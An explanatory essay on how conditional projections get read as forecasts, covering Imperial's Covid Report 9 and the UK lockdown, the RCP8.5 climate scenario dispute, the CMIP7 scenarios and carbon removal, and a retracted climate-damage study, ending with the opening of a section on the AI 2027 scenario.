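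The range in the last row depends on how early the measures start. The team modelled a government that switched distancing and school closures on whenever weekly intensive-care cases passed a threshold, and off when cases fell. A threshold of 60 cases gave the lower figure and one of 400 gave the higher.

Ferguson and colleagues stated plainly that suppression would leave most people without immunity, so the epidemic would return when the rules ended. More effective suppression would lead to a larger return. Distancing would have to be in force at least two-thirds of the time until a vaccine arrived, perhaps 18 months later. They wrote that it was "not at all certain that suppression will succeed long term".

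Report 9 nevertheless concluded that suppression was "the only viable strategy at the current time". The simulation alone could not support that conclusion, because the team had explicitly set aside the ethical and economic effects of both strategies and so could not weigh 18 months of closures against the deaths. They ruled out mitigation on a judgement from outside the model, that a government must not let demand for hospital beds exceed capacity many times over. Ministers shared that judgement, and most people in Britain probably did too.

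### Twelve days in March

On Thursday 12 March the government moved from trying to contain the virus to trying to delay it. It asked people with a new cough or a fever to stay at home for seven days, and stopped testing people with mild symptoms. The public inquiry into the pandemic, chaired by the retired judge Baroness Hallett, later found that containment had already failed. According to the BBC, the Inquiry also found that Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, had not wanted Britain to be the first country to abandon containment.

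SAGE met on Friday 13 March. According to its minutes, the data reaching modellers were five to seven days old, and members now believed the country had more cases than they had thought. They also agreed unanimously that trying to suppress the virus completely would cause a second peak. That evening Johnson's chief adviser, Dominic Cummings, and the data adviser Ben Warner concluded that the existing plan would overwhelm the health service. They and others spent the weekend of 14 and 15 March urging Johnson to adopt much tighter rules.

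On Monday 16 March SAGE considered the Imperial paper and advised further social distancing as soon as possible. That afternoon Johnson asked everyone to avoid unnecessary contact, work from home if they could and stay away from pubs and theatres. He also asked whole households to isolate for 14 days if one member fell ill. Imperial published Report 9 the same day. In a supplementary statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), Ferguson said that he had also asked for and gained access that day to the health service's daily hospital data for the modelling groups. The team had written Report 9 without those data.

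Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, told MPs on 17 March that keeping deaths below 20,000 would be a good outcome. On 18 March SAGE advised closing schools nationwide, and ministers announced that schools would close at the end of the week. On 19 March Johnson said that Britain could turn the tide within twelve weeks, and the next day he ordered pubs, restaurants and gyms to close. London's shopping streets were still busy that weekend, according to a message reprinted in the BBC's *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story*.

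On Monday 23 March SAGE raised its estimate of the reproduction number to between 2.6 and 2.8 and reported that the number of patients in intensive care was doubling every three to four days. That evening 27 million people watched Johnson tell them to stay at home.

### What the report added

The timing is ambiguous by the test of influence set out earlier. The government announced its new measures within hours of publication, so the published paper can't have caused them, but Imperial's results had been circulating for some time. *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 22 November 2023* (2023), published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, includes evidence that Ferguson emailed Warner an earlier paper on 10 March and was "extremely keen" that the prime minister should see it. That paper, dated 6 March, is in the Inquiry's archive as *Timing and triggering of non-pharmaceutical interventions to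 reduce Covid-19 mortality and healthcare* (2025).

Between 6 and 16 March the structure of the simulation stayed the same, but the numbers for intensive care changed. Ferguson and colleagues wrote that they had reached their conclusion "in the last few days", after patients in Italy and Britain showed that demand for critical care would be twice the planning estimate, and after the health service became surer of how many beds it could provide. Even at the original estimate, a mitigated epidemic would have needed several times the beds that Britain had. Anyone who trusted the bed count could therefore have calculated before 16 March that the plan would exceed hospital capacity.

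Report 9 was also one of four papers that SAGE's modelling subgroup drew on for the view it reached on 16 March. Because SAGE exists to give ministers a single consensus, as Hallett (2025) explains in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, Imperial's contribution is hard to isolate. The witnesses closest to the decision played it down. Cummings told the Inquiry that models had not been a big part of the move towards lockdown, and Simmons reports in *The Covid Inquiry is exposing lockdown's dodgy models* that Warner's written evidence partly supports him. Cummings had an interest in this account, since it gives the credit to his own circle. Warner's support is worth more, because a data adviser gains little by saying that models mattered less than people think.

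The strongest evidence against a large effect is that Italy locked down nationally on 9 March and Spain on 14 March, both before Report 9 was published. With intensive-care cases doubling every few days, British ministers would almost certainly have ordered a lockdown eventually. Report 9 could have affected how soon they did it, which would be a smaller effect but still an important one when infections are growing exponentially.

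Report 9 probably also affected how ministers saw the choice. They had never planned to do nothing, so the figure relevant to their decision was the 250,000 deaths projected under the best version of the plan they were following, not the 510,000 projected with no action. The larger number got the publicity anyway, and politicians later found such projections useful. When Donald Trump extended America's distancing guidelines on 29 March, he quoted the report's projection of 2.2 million American deaths with no action and said that holding deaths to between 100,000 and 200,000 would mean his administration had done a very good job. Almost any policy would look successful when compared with that projection.

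### Checking the code

Outsiders couldn't inspect the program when the government was relying on it. Ferguson wrote on Twitter on 22 March that it consisted of thousands of lines of undocumented code, written more than thirteen years earlier to model flu pandemics. Imperial released a tidied version in late April, after engineers from Microsoft and elsewhere helped rewrite it. Programmers quickly found that it could give different answers when run twice with the same starting settings, and some critics demanded that the government discard everything based on it.

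In *CovidSim Report 9*, Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon then published the files needed to regenerate the paper's main tables. Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, ran them for CODECHECK, a scheme in which an independent person tries to reproduce a paper's results. Most of his numbers were within 5% of the originals, and he issued a certificate. This answered the suspicion that bad programming had produced the results. It couldn't show whether the assumptions were right, because Eglen used the same ones.

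In "The impact of uncertainty on predictions of the CovidSim epidemiological code", published in *Nature Computational Science* in 2021, Wouter Edeling and colleagues tested the program's assumptions. CovidSim has 940 input parameters, too many to try in every combination, so the researchers selected about sixty that might matter and gave each a range of plausible values. Their method concentrated computing time on the inputs that turned out to have the most effect. Nineteen parameters accounted for most of the variation in the results. Among the most influential were the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the delay before sick people isolate, and how far distancing reduces contacts.

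Edeling's team found that the model magnified uncertainty in these inputs by up to 300%. Roughly, if the inputs are uncertain by 10%, the predicted deaths may be uncertain by about 30%. The team also found that the model's output fitted what had happened in Britain poorly, even when they allowed for the uncertain inputs. They concluded that modellers must also question the model's structure and the choice of scenario.

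These results cast more doubt on any single death toll from the program than on the advice. Ferguson and colleagues had reported that the relative merits of the policies hardly changed when they varied R0 between 2.0 and 2.6, or the fatality ratio between 0.25% and 1%. A minister can still choose between two strategies when both totals are badly wrong if the gap between them is larger than the error, as it was here. But the team tested its assumptions about the virus more thoroughly than its assumptions about the public's behaviour.

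### Testing a projection that people acted on

Report 9 projected 510,000 deaths in Britain if the government took no measures and people carried on as normal. The government did take measures and people changed their behaviour, so the lower death toll in 2020 does not prove that Ferguson was wrong, as critics have often claimed. A warning that persuades people to act will usually look mistaken afterwards. Loblay, Freebairn and Occhipinti (2023), in *Conceptualising the value of simulation modelling for public engagement with policy*, found that some scholars now treat models as "volatile technologies that generate social effects", a description that fits an epidemic projection on the evening news.

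The outcome can't confirm the projection of 510,000 deaths any more than it can refute it, so subtracting the actual deaths from the projected ones doesn't show how many lives the lockdown saved. Some of the difference is due to people who would have stayed at home without an order.

Other parts of a conditional projection can still be checked, including its inputs. A later Imperial study led by Edward Knock estimated that about 1.0% of people infected early in England's epidemic died, close to the 0.9% in Report 9. Runs whose conditions came closer to being met can also be compared with what happened. Report 9 projected between 8,700 and 39,000 deaths over two years at its central R0 if Britain adopted all four suppression measures. Britain adopted those measures and more, but England alone had about 48,600 deaths in the first wave. The projection closest to actual British policy was too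 optimistic because the virus was spreading faster than the central run assumed and had spread further by the time the measures began.

In April 2020 a team including researchers at Uppsala University applied Report 9's framework to Sweden's comparatively light rules and projected a median of 96,000 deaths. Ferguson's team didn't make this projection, but it does test their approach, because Sweden largely kept those rules. The country had fewer than 6,000 deaths by the end of the summer. The most likely explanation for the difference is that Swedes cut their contacts by much more than the modellers had allowed for.

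### Four thousand deaths a day

The British government used projections again in the autumn. On 31 October 2020, as Johnson announced a second lockdown for England, Vallance showed television viewers curves from several modelling groups. The highest, from Public Health England and Cambridge University, passed 4,000 deaths a day in December, compared with about 1,000 at the spring peak. The scenarios assumed no change in policy or behaviour over the winter. Because the lockdown changed policy, the number of deaths in December could not show whether the curve was right.

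The curve used to support the November lockdown could be checked against actual deaths before the lockdown began, so critics didn't have to argue about what would have happened without it. Carl Heneghan of Oxford University and Daniel Howdon of the University of Leeds pointed out that the curve showed about 1,000 deaths a day at the start of the month, several times the real number. The projection was about three weeks old, and the Cambridge group had since produced lower figures.

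Vallance told MPs on 3 November that he regretted it if people had been frightened. Two days later the Office for Statistics Regulation, the watchdog for official figures, called on the government to publish the data and assumptions behind the models it quoted in public. It warned that failing to do so could confuse people and undermine confidence in the numbers. A survey of 2,025 adults in England began the same day, and about half of them thought the uncertainty in the science had been conveyed little or not at all (Gooberman-Hill, Taylor and colleagues, 2024, *Public views of coronavirus science and scientists*).

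### Who chooses the scenarios

In December 2021 the dispute moved from how officials presented scenarios to how they commissioned them. The Omicron variant was spreading fast, and modellers had given ministers alarming scenarios for January. On Twitter, Fraser Nelson, editor of *The Spectator*, asked Graham Medley, chair of SAGE's modelling subgroup, why the modellers had left out a scenario in which Omicron was much milder than the previous variant. Medley replied, "We generally model what we are asked to model", and said that decision-makers were mostly interested in situations where they might have to decide something.

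This makes some sense. A minister who wants to know whether hospitals can cope needs to see the cases in which they might not, and modellers who chose their own questions would be taking over part of the minister's job. But restrictions also do harm, so a minister weighing them needs to know how likely the mild case is, and Medley's answer implied that nobody had asked. If modellers present only scenarios that call for action, action will look necessary even if each scenario is sound.

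England added no further restrictions before Christmas 2021, so this time the scenarios' condition that ministers do nothing more broadly held. The modelling subgroup had given a range of 600 to 6,000 deaths a day at the peak under that condition, but deaths peaked at fewer than 300. Omicron was milder than the modellers had assumed, and many people had cancelled their plans of their own accord. Ministers had read the scenarios and still declined to act, which shows that alarming projections do not always persuade governments.

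### The price of a week

In November 2025 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its findings on how the four governments of the United Kingdom had made their decisions. The *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* describes the response as "too little, too late". It rejects the claim that the lockdown of 23 March was wrong and says it should have come a week earlier. It adds that "modelling shows" about 23,000 fewer people would then have died in England before 1 July 2020.

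The estimate of how many deaths an earlier lockdown would have prevented is also a projection from Imperial. Knock's team fitted a model to England's hospital, death and infection data, then reran it with an earlier lockdown. In the rerun, first-wave deaths fell from 48,600 to 25,600, with a credible range of 15,900 to 38,400, or about 10,000 to 33,000 fewer deaths.

A week makes so much difference because of exponential growth. If infections double every *d* days, they multiply by 2^(7/*d*) in a week.

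| Doubling time | Growth in one week | Infections avoided by stopping growth a week earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 5.0 times | 80% |
| 4 days | 3.4 times | 70% |
| 5 days | 2.6 times | 62% |
| 7 days | 2.0 times | 50% |

In mid-March SAGE thought cases were doubling every five or six days. A week later it estimated a doubling time of three to four days for intensive care. That revision alone roughly doubles the estimated benefit of acting early. The Inquiry's estimate, a cut of 48%, is lower than the table's figure for any of those doubling times. One likely reason is that people were already reducing their contacts in the week before the lockdown, which left less growth for an earlier order to prevent.

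The Inquiry's executive summary stated the estimate more confidently than Knock's paper had. The paper said that an earlier lockdown "could have" reduced deaths, and the main body of the Inquiry's report, some 800 pages long, kept that caution. The executive summary said that modelling "has established" the reduction. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* said that the delay "led to" 23,000 more deaths.

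In GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, Heneghan and his colleague Tom Jefferson accused the Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as settled historical fact. The statistics regulator largely agreed about the wording. In *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry*, a letter to the Inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah, Humpherson (2026) questioned the word "established" and warned that the summary risked misleading readers about what the 23,000 referred to, because Knock's paper hadn't spelled out the calculation's counterfactual.

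*Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the reply, conceded that "established" was too definitive. The regulator had confirmed with Ferguson that the estimate accounted for voluntary restrictions in the week before a mandatory lockdown. Connah answered that Knock's paper had not made this clear, and he promised stricter checks on statistics in future summaries. He maintained that the finding about timing rested on all the evidence and would stand without the model. He was right about the direction of the effect, since stopping exponential growth sooner leaves fewer people infected. But only a model can estimate how many lives that would have saved, and that estimate is what most of the public heard.

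A second objection is that the lockdown did not start the first wave's decline. *The politics of timing and the fear of speaking out*, in the newsletter Trust the Evidence, notes that deaths in Britain peaked on 8 April. People who died of the virus typically did so about three weeks after catching it, so infections must have peaked in mid-March, before the lockdown. Report 9 itself assumed 5.1 days from infection to symptoms, five more to reach hospital and eight to sixteen days there, or 18 to 26 days in total. On those figures, deaths among people infected on 23 March would mostly have come between 10 and 18 April, after the peak. Wood, Wit and colleagues, statisticians who have long questioned the official account, add that a graph shown to Johnson on 24 March put the peak at around 15 to 20 April, at least a week too late.

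The argument that infections peaked before the lockdown is serious, although Knock's team, using more kinds of data, found that only the lockdown brought R consistently below 1. Even if infections had begun to fall before 23 March, the order may have made them fall faster and so saved many lives. An early peak would mean that the advice of 16 March, together with ordinary caution, did more than the official account allows. It would also mean that earlier advice could have achieved more, and an earlier legal order less, than that account implies. This is compatible with the Inquiry's finding that the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary if the voluntary measures had come sooner.

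## Climate scenarios and the worst case called business as usual

In 2011 researchers published four pathways for the greenhouse gases in the atmosphere up to 2100. The highest, RCP8.5, described a world that adopts no climate policy and burns far more coal. Like Report 9's estimate of 510,000 deaths, it assumed that governments would do nothing. Ferguson's team had called that assumption unlikely, but many papers and news reports called RCP8.5 "business as usual", which readers naturally took to mean the future they should expect. Scientists argued over the label for years, and the newest set, published in 2026, contains no pathway as high.

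### From coal use to a coral tank

An emissions scenario begins in an integrated assessment model, a simulation of the economy, energy use and farming. Modellers supply a storyline about population, income, technology and policy, and the model calculates which fuels people would burn, how they would use land and so how much they would emit each year. Other researchers adjust the early years to match measured emissions, and simple climate models convert the emissions into concentrations of each gas in the air. Earth system models, which simulate the atmosphere, oceans and ice on supercomputers, then calculate temperature and rainfall across the globe. Their grids are too coarse for most local uses, so specialists refine the results and correct known biases before passing them to people who study impacts, such as an engineer planning power lines or a biologist warming corals in a tank.

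The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) asks dozens of modelling centres to run the same scenarios so that others can compare the results. Work on its sixth round, CMIP6, lasted from 2015 to 2020, according to *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026). The first five years of the projection period had passed by the time the centres finished the climate runs.

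The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments, had tried to shorten this process. Until then modellers had started with stories about society and ended with the climate. *The politics of anticipation* (Beck and Mahony, 2018) describes a 2007 meeting where experts planned to fix the end points first, so that climate and economic modellers could both work from them. They defined each end point by its radiative forcing, the change in the planet's energy balance in watts per square metre. In RCP8.5, RCP stands for "representative concentration pathway" and 8.5 is the forcing in 2100.

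For carbon dioxide alone, a standard approximation is

*F* = 5.35 × ln(*C*/*C*₀)

where *C* is the concentration and *C*₀ is its level before industry. Every doubling adds about 3.7 watts, and a forcing of 8.5 corresponds to nearly five times the pre-industrial level. (In RCP8.5 itself, methane and other gases supply part of the forcing.)

The new method saved time, but it also made the assumptions harder to see. A climate modeller could run RCP8.5 without knowing what it assumed about coal, and an engineer who used the results received a temperature labelled with a code name.

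### Why the pathways have no odds

The IPCC's 2013 report projected warming of 4.3 °C by the end of the century under RCP8.5, with a "likely" range of 3.2 to 5.4 °C. "Likely" is a term from the panel's fixed scale of probability words, and here it refers to how the climate would respond if emissions followed RCP8.5. The panel gave no probability that emissions would follow it, which a reader who saw "likely" beside 5.4 °C could easily miss.

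The panel had reasons for not giving its scenarios probabilities. Emissions depend on what governments decide, partly after reading the panel's reports. It has also described its work since 1990 as "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral", and giving a low-emissions pathway a 5% chance would look a lot like advising governments to abandon it. Experts also disagree on how to calculate the odds. Van Vuuren and colleagues, who designed the newest pathways, acknowledge that several groups have produced probabilities for future emissions, but they give none themselves because the methods need subjective judgements that many other researchers don't share.

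One of those attempts, *Probabilistic Projections of Baseline 21st Century CO2 Emissions* (2019), found that the successor to RCP8.5 could be read as a "tail-risk scenario", a possible but improbable extreme. The researchers added that the probability of such extremes depended on their model and the beliefs they used as inputs.

Without official probabilities, people infer them from other figures. The designers of RCP8.5 chose it to represent roughly the top tenth of the high-emissions scenarios then in the literature. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* explains that this doesn't give it a 10% chance of happening, because nobody designed those scenarios to be equally likely. If the landfill engineer ran her model twenty more times with waste growing at 5%, that growth rate would be no more likely than before.

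### How the label spread

The 2011 paper that introduced RCP8.5 called it "a relatively conservative business as usual case", as quoted in *Forecasts of the trend in global-mean temperature to 2100* (2020). The label was less odd then than it looks now, because global carbon dioxide emissions had grown by 30% in the previous decade and coal use by nearly 50%, and clean energy was still expensive in most countries.

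RCP8.5 was also the only one of the four pathways without climate policy, so researchers comparing action with inaction had to use it for inaction. The ordinary name for that side of the comparison was "business as usual". A study of coral reefs, *A framework for experimental scenarios of global change in marine systems*, uses the phrase to mean no future efforts to cut emissions. *Weathering Adaptation* (2019), a paper on planning electricity grids, goes further and describes a path on which emissions "increase at current rates" until 2100, turning the condition that nobody adopts a climate policy into a continuing trend. When Scientific American reported on the dispute in 2020, it explained the phrase as the outcome the world would reach. The landfill projection lost its condition in the same way between the engineer's report and the headline.

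RCP8.5 was also convenient to use. The grid planners used it and RCP4.5 because those were the two pathways with local data readily available for California. The data existed because a 2015 analysis for the state's water planners had selected those pathways. High emissions also produce a signal that stands out from natural variation, so modellers need fewer runs to detect an effect.

The IPCC's position shifted slowly. *Impacts and risks of "realistic" global warming projections for the 21st century* (2024) lists the panel's 2013 report among the works that treated the highest scenario as business as usual. In its next report, in 2021, the panel said that the likelihood of scenarios such as RCP8.5 "is considered low" because of developments in energy. But that remark appeared more than two hundred pages into the report, which still used RCP8.5's successor, SSP5-8.5, for its highest projections.

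### What each side measured

In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi calculated that RCP8.5 needed global coal use to rise about fivefold by 2100, which they called "exceptionally unlikely". Demand is a bigger obstacle to that increase than supply, because someone would have to buy all that coal while solar and wind power kept getting cheaper. Some critics add that the scenario would use more coal than the world's recoverable reserves, but known reserves are no more a fixed limit here than they were in *The Limits to Growth*.

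Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist, and Glen Peters, a climate policy researcher, brought the argument to a wide audience in *Nature* in January 2020. They compared RCP8.5, in which emissions rise steeply, with the International Energy Agency's outlook under existing policies, in which emissions stay roughly level. From this they expected warming of about 3 °C by 2100. They asked researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely one, partly because doing so could make the goals of the Paris Agreement look less achievable than they were.

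Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist and long-standing critic of climate scenarios, published a broader test with Ritchie and Matthew Burgess in 2022. They took hundreds of scenarios from the IPCC's databases and kept those whose growth in fossil-fuel emissions matched the record since 2005 and the energy agency's projections to 2050. Most of the scenarios they kept projected between 2 and 3 °C of warming by 2100.

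Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended RCP8.5 in August 2020 in a *PNAS* paper called "RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions". They added up the carbon dioxide emitted since 2005, including emissions from clearing forests, and found that the total was within 1% of the RCP8.5 figure. They also judged RCP8.5 the best match out to mid-century under existing policies, and wrote that "if RCP8.5 did not exist, we'd have to create it". Cumulative emissions are a sensible measure because they largely determine how much the planet warms.

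But they don't distinguish pathways well early on. Suppose emissions start at 40 billion tonnes a year in two worlds, then stay level in one and grow by 2% a year in the other.

| Period | Total, level emissions (billion tonnes) | Total, 2% growth (billion tonnes) | Gap in totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 200 | 208 | 4% |
| 15 years | 600 | 692 | 15% |
| 80 years | 3,200 | 7,750 | 142% |

By the fifteenth year, annual emissions in the growing world are 32% higher, more than twice the gap in the totals. Total emissions over fifteen years are therefore a weak test of what happens by 2100, just as growth in the 1970s and 1980s was a weak test of World3. Hausfather and Peters also replied that the match relied on emissions from land use, which are hard to measure, and that fossil-fuel emissions had been running below the pathway. Later data support them. Global emissions over the past decade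 have stayed closer to RCP4.5, according to McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) in *Factcheck*, although Hausfather was not neutral, having taken part in the dispute.

Other scientists defended the use of high scenarios but not the label. Some dangers appear only at high levels of warming, and researchers need to study them. Warming may also release carbon dioxide and methane from soils and permafrost, so the air could reach the concentrations in RCP8.5 even if people emit less than the scenario assumes. Michael Mann, a climate scientist who objected to the *Nature* commentary on the day it appeared, noted that projections based on the IPCC's reports usually gave 3 to 5 °C for business as usual. Gavin Schmidt of NASA was content to drop the phrase, but wrote in *BAU wow wow* (2020) that doing so was "just not very substantive".

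Schmidt is right that the physics is the same under any name, but the name matters to a flood planner. If she thinks RCP8.5 is the expected future, she will build to it and consider that ordinary prudence. She needs to know it is an extreme to decide whether protecting against it is worth the money.

### A lower ceiling

The seventh round of modelling, CMIP7, replaces the old scenarios with seven new ones, which the IPCC will use in its next assessment. Van Vuuren and colleagues judged that emissions on the scale of SSP5-8.5 had "become implausible", citing the falling cost of renewable energy, the arrival of climate policy and recent emissions. In the new top scenario, called High, governments abandon their climate policies, countries turn inward, and renewable energy costs stop falling, perhaps because materials are scarce.

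Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran the highest scenario from each generation through the same simple climate model:

| Highest scenario | Assessment that used it | Warming in 2100 (°C) | Range (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1FI | 2001 and 2007 | 4.6 | 3.5–6.1 |
| RCP8.5 | 2013 | 4.9 | 3.7–6.5 |
| SSP5-8.5 | 2021 | 4.6 | 3.5–6.2 |
| High | next assessment | 3.3 | 2.6–4.4 |

In the High scenario, people emit about 3,820 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2024 and 2100, half as much as in SSP5-8.5. The range in the last row still extends above 4 °C, because the climate may be more sensitive than the best estimate. Temperatures in High also keep rising after 2100, and Hausfather puts the chance of passing 4 °C by 2150 at around 60%.

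Van Vuuren and colleagues wrote that High "is not a 'business-as-usual' scenario", and they dropped the no-policy baseline. A Medium scenario extends the policies in force in 2025 and reaches 2.9 °C, but they warn against treating it as the most likely outcome either. They still assign no probabilities, though they do give a rough indication of likelihood. They require every scenario to be plausible, which they define as having a "non-negligible likelihood", and they expect people to find the scenarios at the edges less likely than those in the middle.

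The designers judge High plausible only on the assumption that climate change does no damage to the economy. The economic model behind the scenario leaves that damage out so that impact researchers don't count it twice, but an economy heading for more than 3 °C of warming would presumably suffer and might emit less. In *Is the New HIGH Climate Scenario Plausible?* (2026), Pielke raises another doubt, citing Jesse Ausubel's 1995 argument that the world had been emitting less carbon per unit of energy since 1900 without any climate policy. If that decline continues by itself, even a world that abandons its climate policies may struggle to emit as much as High assumes.

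In a 2025 executive order, the Trump administration criticised the use of RCP8.5. In May 2026 President Trump wrote that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted its projections were wrong. McSweeney and colleagues answered that the IPCC does not make or retire scenarios, and that RCP8.5 was never a forecast. Both points are correct, but many scientists had spent years calling RCP8.5 business as usual, so a politician who treats it as a failed forecast is reading it much as they presented it.

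Two of the people behind the new scenarios explain the change differently. Detlef van Vuuren, who led the design, says RCP8.5 was never a likely outcome. Chris Smith, a co-author, says it was a plausible future in 2010 and the world has since "bent the curve" of emissions. Today's policies lead to about 1.7 °C less warming than SSP5-8.5. Hausfather credits roughly 0.7 °C of that difference to real progress and the rest to a baseline that was never likely. By his estimate, measuring climate policy against SSP5-8.5 makes its success look more than twice as large as it is. Trump made the same kind of comparison in March 2020, when he measured his administration's record against a projection of 2.2 million deaths.

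### How carbon removal entered the pathways

In 2007, the planners had to choose a forcing of either 2.9 or 2.6 for the lowest of the four pathways. They knew that governments, especially in the European Union, wanted a pathway with very low emissions. Beck and Mahony report that only one modelling group had produced a 2.6 pathway, which made it hard to call representative. Malte Meinshausen, Bill Hare and others argued that leaving it out would itself be "policy prescriptive", because scientists would then never assess that future and politicians would never consider it.

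Even the team that produced the 2.6 pathway doubted its feasibility. It relied on bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS), in which farmers grow crops that absorb carbon dioxide, power stations burn the crops, and engineers capture the gas and bury it. Nobody had done this at close to the required scale. A committee checked the pathway's logic and calculations, and four other modelling exercises reproduced the result, all using BECCS. The committee recommended the pathway but warned that its assumptions would be "very challenging to achieve". The agreement among the models was weaker evidence than it looked, because models that use similar methods to select options tend to produce the same result.

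Climate models include carbon removal partly because the remaining carbon budget is small. *Probabilistic Projections of Baseline 21st Century CO2 Emissions* cites estimates that, from the start of 2018, people could emit about 590 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C, and about 1,500 billion for 2 °C. At 40 billion tonnes a year, those budgets would last about 15 and 37 years. If emissions in a model can't fall fast enough to stay within the budget, the model has no solution unless it includes removing carbon dioxide from the air later.

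The second is discounting. Many of these models calculate the cheapest route to a target, and they give future costs less weight than present ones. Suppose, with invented prices, that cutting a tonne of emissions today costs $100 and removing a tonne in fifty years will cost $200.

| Discount rate | Present cost of removing a tonne in fifty years | Cheaper choice in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $122 | Cut now |
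| 2% | $74 | Remove later |
| 5% | $17 | Remove later |

With a 5% discount rate, the model would select later carbon removal even if it cost $1,000 a tonne. Most of the people who would have to do this work are not yet born, and the choice of discount rate determines how much of it the model assigns to them.

Most published pathways to 2 °C relied heavily on carbon removal, and the few that used little or none cost substantially more. Carbon Brief's *Timeline* notes that modellers relied on bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) before anyone had demonstrated it at a commercial scale. Chatham House quotes the IPCC's caution that "no such plants have been built and tested at scale".

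Beck and Mahony, who study the relations between science and politics, claim that the panel nevertheless "performed an important legitimating function" for BECCS. The committee had tested whether the calculation was sound, which is much easier than testing whether societies would turn huge areas of land over to fuel crops. Once the pathway was in the official set, it seemed to show that warming could still be limited to 2 °C. Negotiators used that finding in the 2015 Paris Agreement, and governments came to expect that carbon removal would be available. Beck and Mahony call this a "world-making" power.

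The claim that scenarios make the world they describe is persuasive for the Paris goals, though the influence ran both ways. European governments favoured a 2 °C limit long before 2007, and their interest helped get the pathway chosen. Delays in cutting emissions then made the goal look out of reach, and the modelling probably kept it alive by moving the missing cuts to later in the century. The claim is harder to accept for BECCS, because the pathways changed what governments promised much more than what anyone built. Engineered removal is still at an early stage, according to Hausfather, nearly twenty years after modellers first relied on it.

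All the new CMIP7 scenarios that bring warming under control include removal, in very different amounts:

| Scenario | Warming in 2100 (°C) | Carbon dioxide removed by 2150 (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| High-to-low | 2.8 | 1,480 |
| Medium-low | 2.3 | 1,450 |
| Low | 1.8 | 1,360 |
| Low-to-negative | 1.7 | 2,360 |
| Very low | 1.6 | 655 |

The scenario with the least warming also needs the least carbon dioxide removal, because its emissions fall early. The low-to-negative scenario ends up almost as cool by removing the equivalent of about sixty years of today's emissions. It puts some 1,750 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide underground, more than the 1,460 billion that one recent study considered a prudent limit.

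### Uzbekistan and the central banks

Central banks add a last model to the chain, which estimates the income lost to warming. The Network for Greening the Financial System, a forum of central bankers and financial supervisors, publishes climate scenarios that banks use to test how their loans would perform. In November 2024 it updated its estimates of economic damage using "The economic commitment of climate change", a paper published in *Nature* that April by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research.

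Kotz and colleagues compared changes in temperature and rainfall with economic output in more than 1,600 regions over about forty years. They estimated how much income each region lost after a bad year, and for how long, then applied those estimates to climate projections. They found that the world was committed to an income loss of 19% by 2050 even if it cut emissions drastically at once, and that the damage would be six times the cost of holding warming to 2 °C. Few economists had found losses so large, and the paper was among the climate studies most mentioned in the media in 2024, according to *Too Big to Fail* (2025), an article from the American Enterprise Institute, where Pielke works.

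*Nature* published two critiques in August 2025. Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang showed that the size of the result depended on faulty data for Uzbekistan, which included huge swings in output from 1995 to 1999 that never happened. Without Uzbekistan, the projected loss by 2100 under high emissions fell from 62% to 23%, close to earlier estimates. Christof Schötz showed that Kotz and colleagues had understated their uncertainty. Neighbouring regions have good and bad years together, so 1,600 regions provide much less information than 1,600 independent economies would. If they provided only as much as 100 independent economies, for instance, the statistical error would be four times as large.

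According to Retraction Watch (2025), the Potsdam team said that they "broadly agree with the issues raised" and had corrected both the data and the method. Their revised estimate for 2050 was 17% instead of 19%, and the range widened from 11–29% to 6–31%. The similar central figure only weakly confirms the original, because the team changed the method at the same time as the data. *Nature* decided that the changes were too extensive for a correction, and the team retracted the paper on 3 December 2025, planning to submit a new version, according to the Potsdam Institute's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025).

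Pielke, in *A Huge Retraction, the Usual Playbook, and Reason for Optimism* (2025), complained that the journal had known of serious flaws for more than eighteen months. The central banks' network adopted the paper during that time. The EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* rightly argues that the threat remains even though the right figure for damage is disputed, but a bank testing its loans needs that figure. Kotz and colleagues could correct their own estimate, but any bank that had already run the 2024 scenarios still had the old one in its results, several steps removed from the Uzbek data.

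## The AI 2027 scenario and its changing dates

The designers of the climate pathways declined to say how likely each one was, and many readers took the highest for a forecast. AI 2027, a story about artificial intelligence published in April 2025 by a small nonprofit called the AI Futures Project, instead had a year in its title and came with numerical models to explain that year. When it appeared, none of its authors thought AI was more likely than not to match the best human experts by the end of 2027. Many readers still took the title for a forecast, and a White House adviser complained when the lead author gave a later date that November.

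### The story and its two endings

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of OpenBrain, a fictional company that builds AI able to do its own research. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, used to forecast AI progress for OpenAI. He resigned partly because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen worked on the story with him full-time, Romeo Dean estimated computing power, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them engaging.

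The AI 2027 team wrote the scenario one period at a time, and when they reached an ending they scrapped the draft and started again. The scenario also draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of companies and governments, and on comments from more than a hundred readers.

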